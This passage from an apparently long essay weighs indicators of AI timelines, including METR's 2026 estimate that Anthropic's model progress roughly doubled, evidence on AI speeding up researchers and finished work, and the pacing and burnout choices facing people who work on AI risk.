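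In the fast scenario, AI generates its own training data and does a growing share of AI research. Agents have mixed success in 2025 and come into wide use in 2026. Researchers make about one major breakthrough a year, probably including one that lets AI learn continuously and another that lets it keep and revise its own notes. Even then, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without a lot of luck. If the fast scenario was right, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

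Several of those indicators have since pointed to the fast scenario. AI has solved problems that occupied mathematicians for decades, which is hard to reconcile with it struggling on tasks longer than a few hours. Mythos showed that a much larger model could still bring a large gain, though Newman had hoped to see such a gain by the end of 2025. Spending on data centres has kept growing rapidly. Agents also arrived almost on schedule. According to Wiblin, tens of thousands of programmers began to report in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects by itself.

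The evidence on breakthroughs is harder to interpret. Wiblin saw agents become useful without progress on continual learning or the other supposed obstacles, because more data and computing made mistakes at each step rare enough for long tasks to succeed. Perhaps the breakthroughs were never necessary, or perhaps AI has gone as far as it can without them. The two views disagree about this, so Newman's indicators for continuous learning and for messy work, such as planning a marketing campaign from a company's scattered files, still distinguish them.

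Newman thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, and feared that outsiders might never see it. METR's work inside Anthropic has partly solved that problem. METR estimates that progress there has doubled. The doubling came years before the slow scenario's end date, which favours the fast scenario, but it isn't decisive because AI also makes researchers twice as fast in the slow scenario. Another doubling without a matching increase in chips would be much stronger evidence.

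Newman also warned against reading too much into slow adoption. Regulation, habit and vested interests can keep AI out of most offices without slowing the companies that build it. But if businesses hold back because they must reorganise their work around AI, he took that as some evidence for a late arrival, because it means AI is still less flexible than a new employee.

### Comparing the indicators

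The ratings below are rough judgments of how useful each indicator is from now on, not of how useful it was in the past.

| Indicator | How well it separates the views | Warning it gives | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with checkable answers | Poorly, since both views predict high scores | Little, once scores near the maximum | Leaked questions; training aimed at the test |
| Time horizons | Moderately | A year or more | Tidy tasks; a 50% success rate; unfamiliar human testers |
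| Speed-up of AI research | Very well, if it covers overall progress | Months to a few years | Staff impressions; larger models; selective publication |
| Trials of messy work | Well | Perhaps a year or more | Few trials; odd set-ups; no common scale |
| Learning on the job | Well if it appears, weakly if it doesn't | Possibly very little | Notes and summaries that pass for learning |
| Revenue | Moderately | A year or more | Short periods; chip shortages; price changes |
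| Productivity across the economy | Poorly | Little or none | Slow adoption; late statistics |
| Employment | Poorly | Little or none | Growing demand; regulation; recessions |

Time horizons are easy to extrapolate, which makes them tempting to overuse. METR's human testers are usually new to the software they work on. Wiblin suggests that someone who already knew it might sometimes need only a tenth of the time, which would make the AI look far less impressive. The success rate matters as well. By METR's rule of thumb, an AI that succeeds at half the tasks of a given length always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Extra attempts help with the tasks it sometimes completes, but a company can't replace its staff with an AI that always fails at a third of their work.

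Passing an automatic test is also easier than producing work that people will accept. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites METR's finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed one popular benchmark. According to the comment, one model's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers did the marking. A comment is a weak source for exact figures, but the problem it describes affects every automatic test.

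Revenue mainly tests Erdil's argument, which depends on growth slowing down. Several more years of rapid growth would undermine it, but wouldn't show that AI can speed up its own development. Productivity and employment are poor guides because normal figures are about equally likely on either view. The rest of the economy may look normal until shortly before an explosion in AI research inside a few companies. Large job losses before any such explosion would fit Erdil's account best, because he expects broad automation to come first and lead to explosive growth.

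Trials of AI on messy work deserve more attention than they get. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, has put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Both were losing money in July 2026. Wiblin says he would change his forecast a great deal if the AI managers began to make a profit and compete with human ones. One of the most useful indicators would be whether the gap between AI's performance on messy and tidy work is growing or shrinking, but Wiblin points out that nobody can yet measure this.

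In March 2026 Paul Christiano wrote that people no longer had strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was not coming soon, and were "flying blind". When AI failed most tests, its low scores were evidence that transformative AI was not close, but it now passes nearly all of them, and high scores are consistent with its arrival in one year or in fifteen.

### What revisions reveal about a forecaster

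A sound forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise or lower a probability on average. Anyone who puts the probability of early arrival at 40% today but expects to put it at 60% next year already has reasons to believe the higher figure, and should raise the estimate now. In the funder's example, there is a 36% chance of seeing the progress, which would raise the probability to 67%, and a 64% chance of not seeing it, which would lower the probability to 25%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 40%.

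The direction of the next change can still be somewhat predictable. The funder's probability will probably fall by 15 points, but it could instead rise by 27. Someone who watches for rare, dramatic signs of an early arrival should therefore expect many small decreases in that probability and an occasional large increase. The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as arrival by the end of 2030, but not to a median date, which can move later merely because time has passed.

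A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster is reacting too slowly. Todd tends to forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, which would produce such a run whenever the new trend continued. A short run is weak evidence. Kokotajlo moved his dates earlier three times in a row in 2026, but if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would all go the same way a quarter of the time. Eight in a row would do so less than 1% of the time.

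Repeated swings in a forecast suggest the opposite fault, overreacting to noise. If a forecaster is sound, the squared changes in a probability, from the first forecast until the answer is known, should add up on average to the starting probability times one minus that probability. From 40%, that is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Going up 20 points and back down adds 0.08, so three such round trips reach the expected total with the forecast still at 40%.

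According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, a wave of early forecasts in late 2024 was followed by a move to later dates in 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026. Greenblatt made the same two moves. Throughout, AI steadily became more useful. It is normal for a careful forecaster to reverse once, but a whole community that reverses twice in about eighteen months, during fairly steady progress, has probably been paying too much attention to the latest release.

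## What do the measurements of 2026 show about the pace of AI?

Since 2024, AI has improved faster than before at tasks with easily checked results, and probably faster still since late 2025. AI itself seems to have caused much of the latest speed-up, though nobody outside the AI companies can confirm how much. AI's effects on finished work are more uneven. AI agents have become far better at freelance projects. Programmers who use AI write much more code but release only somewhat more software.

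### Public benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a good public test of whether AI progress has sped up. It covers four measures of ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score; METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML, in which AI writes code for machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, which means constant progress, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A more flexible curve nearly always fits old data better, so they judged the curves by their forecasts instead. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

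Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On these, the best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But on individual measures, several curves that keep bending upwards did about as well. So the data can't show whether AI moved once to a faster steady pace or is still gaining speed. After a few years, these two possibilities lead to very different dates.

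WeirdML showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted its scores best. It gives an AI only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on working under such limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. Still, the exception fits a pattern, because the three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

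Growth in METR's time horizon sped up over the same period. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster rate at a doubling every four months. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 11-fold at the seven-month rate and 64-fold at the four-month rate.

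At the faster rate, AI's time horizon soon exceeds the longest task in METR's test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for more than a hundred software tasks. In January 2026 METR raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But the longest takes only 30 hours, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, already had a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months, it goes from 14 hours to 30 in about four and a half months. Mythos probably reached 30 hours sooner. Todd estimated from its other scores that its horizon was around 40 hours at 50% success and around 6 hours at 80%.

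To estimate the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the AI fails. Once an AI completes most of the longest tasks, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can shift the estimate by many hours. Adding longer tasks is slow because METR measures a task's length by how long human experts take to complete it. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time, is still within the range the test covers, so it is the more useful figure for now.

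An AI's horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and possibly more than 100 times longer. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. An AI with a 30-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore have a horizon of 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks, on easily checked programming, but only 10 to 15 hours on ordinary company work.

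### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public benchmarks leave out models that companies use internally before releasing them, or never release at all. METR studied some of these models at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

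Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Reasoning models arrived during that earlier period, so its rate already includes much of the speed-up that Epoch AI found. If METR is right, Anthropic has sped up again since then.

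The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index (AECI). Anthropic's best scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR estimates that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

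The ratio also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is only the scores becoming more accurate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first explanation would be a reason to prefer the lower figure, but the public data can't show which explanation is right.

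Including unreleased models makes a lasting change in pace more plausible. The results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to defend. This partly answers the earlier worry that progress had returned to normal after Mythos, although outsiders mostly could not see the new models at the time.

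Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

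So the public can examine the evidence that scores are rising faster, but has to trust METR about the cause. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its AI. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR depends on companies for future access, which could tempt it to be lenient, but it openly criticised the redactions. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain its answer.

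The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August the company publicly reported that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2, and that METR derived 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

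### How much faster AI makes researchers

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Bot Mutiny adds that AI still could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

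If AI has nearly doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because they mainly improve algorithms, which are only part of what makes AI better. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates the speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. At the growth rates that Google DeepMind estimated, computing supplies a factor of 3.75 a year and algorithms a factor of 3. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth, a factor of about 127, into one. If computing still supplies only 3.75, algorithms must supply about 34, more than three years of their usual progress.

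Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Improving algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing. Doubling progress with the same computing then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her final estimate of the increase in labour to about 10 times. She means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which achieves more than hiring ten times as many people because people in large teams slow each other down.

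This matches what the staff reported. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its own trials show why. In early 2025, it let experienced open-source developers use AI on a random half of their tasks, and those tasks took 19% longer. Many of the developers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped.

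METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18% (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more). For the new recruits, it cut task time by an estimated 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

But the trial had become much harder to run, because it only works if developers submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they were holding some tasks back, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. If a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 90% of the time on three and 5% on the other seven, the true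 average saving is about 30%. If the developer holds back those three, the trial would measure only 5%. METR thinks its results are probably a lower bound for these developers.

Asking researchers what they would give up to keep AI may be more reliable than asking how much faster it makes them. Tadepalli reports that when OpenAI asked this, the median researcher would trade 30% of the team's computing, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. A sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its computing for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, than its best AI. He suspects that few people at Anthropic would make that trade.

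This is a good reason to doubt the polls, though OpenAI's question does not measure the same thing. GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the answers leave out everything AI had contributed up to then. The table converts the trial results into the same form as the other estimates. A figure below 1 means AI slowed people down.

| People and period | Evidence | Speed of their own work with AI |
|---|---|---|
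| Experienced open-source developers, early 2025 | Randomised trial | 0.84 times |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | Randomised trial with missing tasks | 1.2 times |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | Randomised trial with missing tasks | 1.04 times |
| Anthropic staff using Mythos, spring 2026 | Survey | 4 times |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Emoji polls | 12 times |
| OpenAI researchers | What they would give up, compared with GPT-5.2 | 1.3 times |

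Better models and differences between the groups explain part of the range, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt put the true figure for Mythos at around 1.6 when staff reported 4. If the October polls exaggerate to a similar degree, the real speed-up is nearer 5 than 12. That is at the low end of Cotra's range before she allows for ideas getting harder to find.

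Computing for experiments could make up some of the difference. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but apparently not in the computing researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company has good reason to give its researchers more computing as they become more productive. He uses Greenblatt's model, in which progress in software is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. If labour alone speeds up sevenfold, software progress becomes about 2.9 times as fast. If the company also has three times as much research computing as expected from the old trend, labour needs to speed up less than threefold for the same result.

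When Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. AI would still be an indirect cause, because its success made the extra computing worth buying. But a speed-up that depends on extra chips can't keep growing as easily as one that needs only better AI. This is probably the best objection to the 80% guess, although outsiders don't know how much research computing Anthropic added.

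### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project used METR's estimate to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland and colleagues first calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. The next table repeats this calculation for other values consistent with the evidence.

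| Overall pace compared with before | If AI caused 80% of the increase | If AI caused 50% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

The lowest values would be unsurprising, since Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. The highest values would mean that the intelligence explosion was further along than even the AI Futures Project believes.

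Some of the group's methods extend recent trends. One extrapolates from how much more AI speeds up software research with each extra point on the Epoch index. It gives a date of December 2027 if the staff's reports of their own speed-up are accurate, and July 2027 if AI made no real difference until a year ago. A small model by Tom Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain an explosion. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about that assumption, so the model can't help settle their dispute.

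The group's larger simulation projects the future many times, each time with different values for the unknown quantities. The runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 gave the earliest date, February 2027. In the typical matching run, AI could judge research ideas as well as a median human researcher by September. That fits poorly with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training.

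The weakest step in the inference is treating 1.7 as known. Suppose a forecaster had expected a speed-up of 1.25, give or take 0.2, and takes METR's evidence to imply 1.7, give or take 0.3. If both errors follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is about 1.4. Forecasters have underestimated AI so often recently that a less confident starting point may be fairer. Starting from 1.25, give or take 0.4, gives a combined estimate of about 1.5. Both estimates are below 1.7, and runs that match them would reach a superhuman researcher later than February.

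METR's estimate is also evidence against the simulation itself, in which such a large speed-up had less than a 4% chance. If someone had been 80% confident in the simulation and 20% confident in a rival model in which the chance was 30%, multiplying each confidence by the matching chance would give weights of about 3.2 and 6, making the rival almost twice as likely to be right. Filtering the runs can't correct for this, because the remaining runs all come from the same model. A better model might give dates just as early. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusions.

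METR's evidence is a good reason to expect a superhuman researcher sooner than forecasters did in August, but a much weaker reason to settle on 2027. METR did not study other fields, so its evidence doesn't show how long AI would then take to match experts in them.

### Finished work

AI has had a smaller effect on the output of finished products than on the individual steps of making them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not increase as much as releases, so users may have gained even less than the increase in releases suggests.

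A slow step elsewhere in the process can produce this kind of gap. Suppose coding is 36% of the work of releasing a program, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and dealing with users. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest, the whole job takes 77% as long, and a team can release 30% more. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only 56% more. The same reasoning may help explain why GDP and employment have changed so little.

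The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents whole projects from real freelance work and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

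These scores suggest that AI is improving even at work a computer cannot grade, since freelance projects rarely have an answer key. The scores rose from one project in forty to two in five within thirteen months, about as steeply as many mathematics benchmarks. The best score is roughly twice that of two other leading models, so it may overstate what most customers can use today. Freelance projects are also more clearly defined than most jobs, since each comes with a brief and ends with a product that someone can compare with a professional's.

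The economic value of a 41% success rate depends partly on how easily clients can spot the failures. A client who can quickly see that a design is wrong loses little by trying AI first and hiring a person for the 59% of projects that fail. But if finding a mistake takes nearly as long as doing the work, as it might with a set of accounts, the client may save almost nothing until the success rate is much higher.

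## How hard should people work when they do not know how long the work will last?

People who work on AI risk have to choose a pace now, though the evidence available in 2026 is consistent with transformative AI arriving anytime from 2027 to after 2040. Athletes face a simpler version of this choice, and researchers have measured what athletes lose when they don't know how far they have left to go.

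### Pacing a race of known length

As Reardon (2012) explains in *Optimal Pacing for Running 400 m and 800 m Track Races*, the mathematician Joseph Keller worked out how a runner should pace a race from two equations. The first describes the runner's movement:

dv/dt + v/τ = f

A runner moving at speed v pushes with a force f per kilogram of body mass, and f can't exceed a fixed maximum. Part of this force makes the runner accelerate (dv/dt). The rest overcomes resistance (v/τ), which grows in proportion to speed. A larger constant τ means less resistance at a given speed.

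The second equation describes the runner's energy:

dE/dt = σ − fv

The runner starts with a limited store of energy, E. It refills at a slow, constant rate σ and drains at a rate equal to force times speed. In the best possible race, the store reaches zero at the finish.

Keller chose the constants to match the world records at 22 distances from 50 yards to 10,000 metres. With those constants, the best plan for a race under 291 metres is to push as hard as possible the whole way. In a longer race, the runner should push at full force for a second or two and then hold a constant speed for most of the distance.

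A constant speed is best because uneven running wastes energy. Holding a speed v takes a force of v/τ, so the runner uses energy at a rate of v²/τ. A runner who spends half the time at 4 metres per second and half at 6 covers the same distance as one who runs at 5 throughout, but uses 4% more energy, because the squares of 4 and 6 average 26, while the square of 5 is 25.

Reardon found that runners ran the first half faster in all 34 world records at 400 metres with a known halfway time, and in 40 of 43 at 800 metres, although Keller's model predicts that the second half will always be faster. He suggests that some substance builds up in the leg muscles until they stop working, and that the body clears it faster when more of it is present, so running hard early leaves more time for clearing. Even when the distance is known, the best pace therefore depends on how fatigue builds up and fades,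 and nobody has a reliable equation for that over years of office work.

### Pacing without knowing what is left

Wingfield, Marino and Skein (2018), in *The influence of knowledge of performance endpoint on pacing strategies*, asked nine well-trained male cyclists to ride 30 km on a stationary bike twice, as fast as they could. In one ride, a screen showed distance covered, speed, power and other figures. In the other, the cyclists could see only their heart rate. The order of the two rides was random.

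The riders took 49.25 minutes on average when they knew how far they had left and 51.04 minutes when they didn't, so not knowing made them 3.6% slower. Without the information, they rode at a cautious, even pace and did not speed up at the end. They rated the two rides as equally hard, so they probably did not realise how much they were holding back.

Nine people is a very small sample. The cyclists also lost their speed and power readings as well as the distance, and losing any of these could have slowed them down. They still knew that the whole ride was 30 km, which is far more than anyone knows about when transformative AI will arrive.

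*Cycling in the Absence of Task-Related Feedback* (Smits, Polman and colleagues, 2016) reports a less clear result from 20 experienced cyclists who rode 20 km. The ten who rode without any readings also lacked a final spurt, but their average time of 30.95 minutes was not significantly different from the other group's 28.86. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the readings don't matter, because the gap was about 7%, larger than in the other trial, and groups of ten are too small to tell such a gap from chance. Both trials fit the idea that people save energy when they can't tell how much is left, and that they lose a modest amount of time by doing so.

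### What carries over to years of work

Keller's equations also show what a runner of unknown distances should fear. Over a race of length T, a runner at constant speed uses v²T/τ of energy and has the starting store E₀ plus σT of refill to spend. Leaving out the first few seconds, the best speed is therefore

v = √(τ(σ + E₀/T))

As the race gets longer, the starting store matters less and the speed falls towards √(τσ), which the runner could keep up indefinitely.

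Suppose a researcher's effort works the same way, with a starting reserve equal to three years of recovery. If a year's output at the sustainable pace is 1, the best pace is 1.41 for a job known to last three years and 1.12 for one known to last twelve. The table shows the total work done before AI arrives. The last column averages over the invented forecast from the opening section, which has its median at the end of 2032, and counts work only up to 2042.

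| Plan | AI arrives after 3 years | AI arrives after 12 years | Average over the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace for 12 years | 3.4 | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| Pace for 3 years, then the sustainable pace | 4.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Pace for 3 years, then 80% of the sustainable pace | 4.2 | 11.4 | 8.2 |
| Pace for 3 years, then nothing | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

For a researcher with a wide forecast, a fast start is slightly better than a steady one if exhaustion only brings them back to the sustainable pace, even though AI may not arrive for decades. They use up their reserve early, when AI is least likely to have arrived already, and lose little afterwards. But if the fast start permanently cuts their yearly output by more than about 5%, the steady pace is better.

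Runners can recover from almost any race, but some people who burn out never return to the same work. A runner also doesn't get faster by studying during the race, while a researcher who spends a year learning may be more useful in every later year, which favours a slower start. Colleagues can replace an exhausted researcher, so a field can withstand more burnout than any one of its members can, although a replacement needs time to learn what the first person knew.

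The table also treats a year's work as equally valuable whenever it happens. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates how likely a date is from how much good a given effort would do if that date were right. Accounting for how much good the effort would do could change the comparison.

### How much extra work long hours produce

A researcher can't necessarily raise output by 41% just by working more. Some of the best evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where working weeks of 70 to 90 hours were common for men. Investigators for a government committee on the workers' health and efficiency recorded hours and output, and Pencavel reanalysed their data in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014).

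His main dataset has 122 weekly observations of four groups in one large factory, and the average week was about 51 hours. Below 49 hours, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49 hours, it rose more and more slowly, peaked at about 63 hours, and then fell. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour one.

Rest days also mattered. For the same number of hours, workers produced about 10% less in weeks when they also worked on Sunday. Pencavel estimates that workers produced slightly more in six eight-hour days than in seven ten-hour days, even though the second schedule was 22 hours longer.

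Pencavel's curve implies that output peaked at 63 hours a week, where it was only about 14% higher than at 49 hours, for 29% more hours. Three years of 63-hour weeks would add 0.42 of a normal year's work. Under the invented forecast, the expected gain falls to 0.37 because AI might arrive before the three years are up. A burnout in 2030 would erase that gain if the long hours caused it and it kept the researcher from working for about six and a half months.

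The data probably understate the harm from long hours, because they leave out workers who fell ill and stayed at home. Many of those who remained were also unusually motivated because their country was at war. But a second dataset, covering 43 women who made shells, shows no clear fall in productivity, although few of them worked much more than 49 hours. Pencavel warns that the threshold varies between jobs and workers. In a follow-up, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), he argues that a long week also harms later work because it leaves too little time to recover.

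Good research ideas are harder to count than artillery shells, so the threshold for research is unclear, but it could be lower. Interconnects' *Burning out*, by a language-model researcher who used to train as an athlete, argues that without rest people lose mental sharpness faster than physical performance, and that overwork leads to narrower and less creative approaches. The same essay also describes core staff at OpenAI who work from nine to nine, six or seven days a week, and love it. Some people probably can work like that without harm, but they are also the most likely to stay, so asking current staff could overstate how common they are.

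### The burnout debate

In July 2022 Anna Salamon, who had worked on AI risk for more than a decade, wrote one of the best-known arguments against sprinting. Several people had told her they were putting parts of their lives on hold because AI was an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (Salamon, 2022), she compares this to borrowing from the future. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may do well to skip a night's sleep, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping as usual.

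How much future work is worth giving up for extra work now depends on the chance that AI arrives first. Suppose that working an extra week this year means losing w weeks of work next year, and that the chance of AI arriving in between is h. If both years' work is equally valuable, the extra week is worth it only if w is less than 1/(1 − h). At the invented forecast's highest hazard rate, 14.3% in 2029, that limit is about 1.2 weeks. Even someone who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within the year should not give up more than two weeks of work next year for one extra week now.

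Salamon would not have been very surprised if the period of highest risk came in a couple of years or in more than thirty. But her main reason for caution was that people don't know what would make AI safe. It can make sense to sacrifice health, friendships and curiosity when you know exactly how to solve a problem, but people who don't know are more likely to need those general strengths than whatever they gain by giving them up. She therefore wanted people to keep their hobbies, learn science outside AI, and practice finishing projects of any kind.

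This argument holds whether transformative AI arrives early or late, so it is more robust than one that depends on the date. It is weaker for people whose next task is clear. An engineer who has to finish a security system before a company trains its next model mostly needs to finish it. Salamon herself favoured doing the obvious work where it existed, as long as it didn't permanently wear people out.

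One reply to her post was that a high rate of burnout might be acceptable. Some people are good enough for a job in AI safety if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. For them, the best choice might be to try the longer week and leave the field if it proves too much, especially if many more people will soon join and make their work matter less.

The argument depends mostly on that last condition. If Pencavel's curve applied to them, they would produce about 1.6 times as much in a 60-hour week as in a 35-hour week. Suppose they keep this up for two years and then leave permanently. Under the invented forecast, they would do more good than someone who works 35 hours a week until AI arrives only if each year's work were worth nearly a third less than the previous year's. The value of work could fall that quickly in a field that is growing very fast, but the most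 important work may instead come shortly before transformative AI arrives.

Salamon conceded that the reply would be right if a single engineering project were nearly all that mattered and each person's contribution lasted only a year or two. But she thought most people would be more productive after two years of experience, which would offset much of the growth in the field. In 2009 she had told herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, perhaps ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort, but thirteen years later she still thought her work mattered.

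In *A simple argument for trying less hard* (Schmied, 2026), Elias Schmied gives a newer reason to work less hard, which doesn't depend on burnout. He points out that people trying to improve the long-term future often can't tell whether they are helping or harming it. A campaign for regulation could produce bad rules, and safety research could help companies build dangerous AI sooner. People doing such work need to notice when they are wrong, but those who push themselves very hard have less time to reflect and a stronger motive to believe in what they are doing. Schmied admits he doesn't know how strong this effect is, or whether arguments for trying harder outweigh it. A reader suggested that a field could still reach sound conclusions if biased people argued with each other, as lawyers do in court. Schmied doubted it, because a company that misjudges its customers eventually goes out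 of business, but nobody gets comparable feedback about the long-term future.

Some people also find they can't simply choose how hard to work. In the comments on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one person says they would work about as hard if they expected transformative AI five years earlier or fifteen years later. They work 50 to 70 hours a week, depending on their projects. Another commenter suggests, without evidence, that burnout comes from effort that never seems to produce results rather than from long hours. If that is right, people who see no progress on a problem could burn out even at a marathon pace.

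### Plans with dates in them

In the spring of 2023, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, chose a pace between the two extremes. In *A freshman year during the AI midgame* (Shlegeris, 2023), he decided to plan as if he had four years before AI progress should substantially change what he did, and then three more before AI transformed the world. He deliberately made the first period shorter than he expected it to be.

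He compared himself to a student starting a four-year degree. Each month is about 2% of the degree, so wasting one is a real loss, but there is still time to explore. He planned to spend about 70% of his effort on his current projects, 20% on learning things with no immediate use, and the rest on preparing for the final period. He had felt "exhausted and wrecked and rushed" for much of the previous year, and guessed that this had made him less productive.

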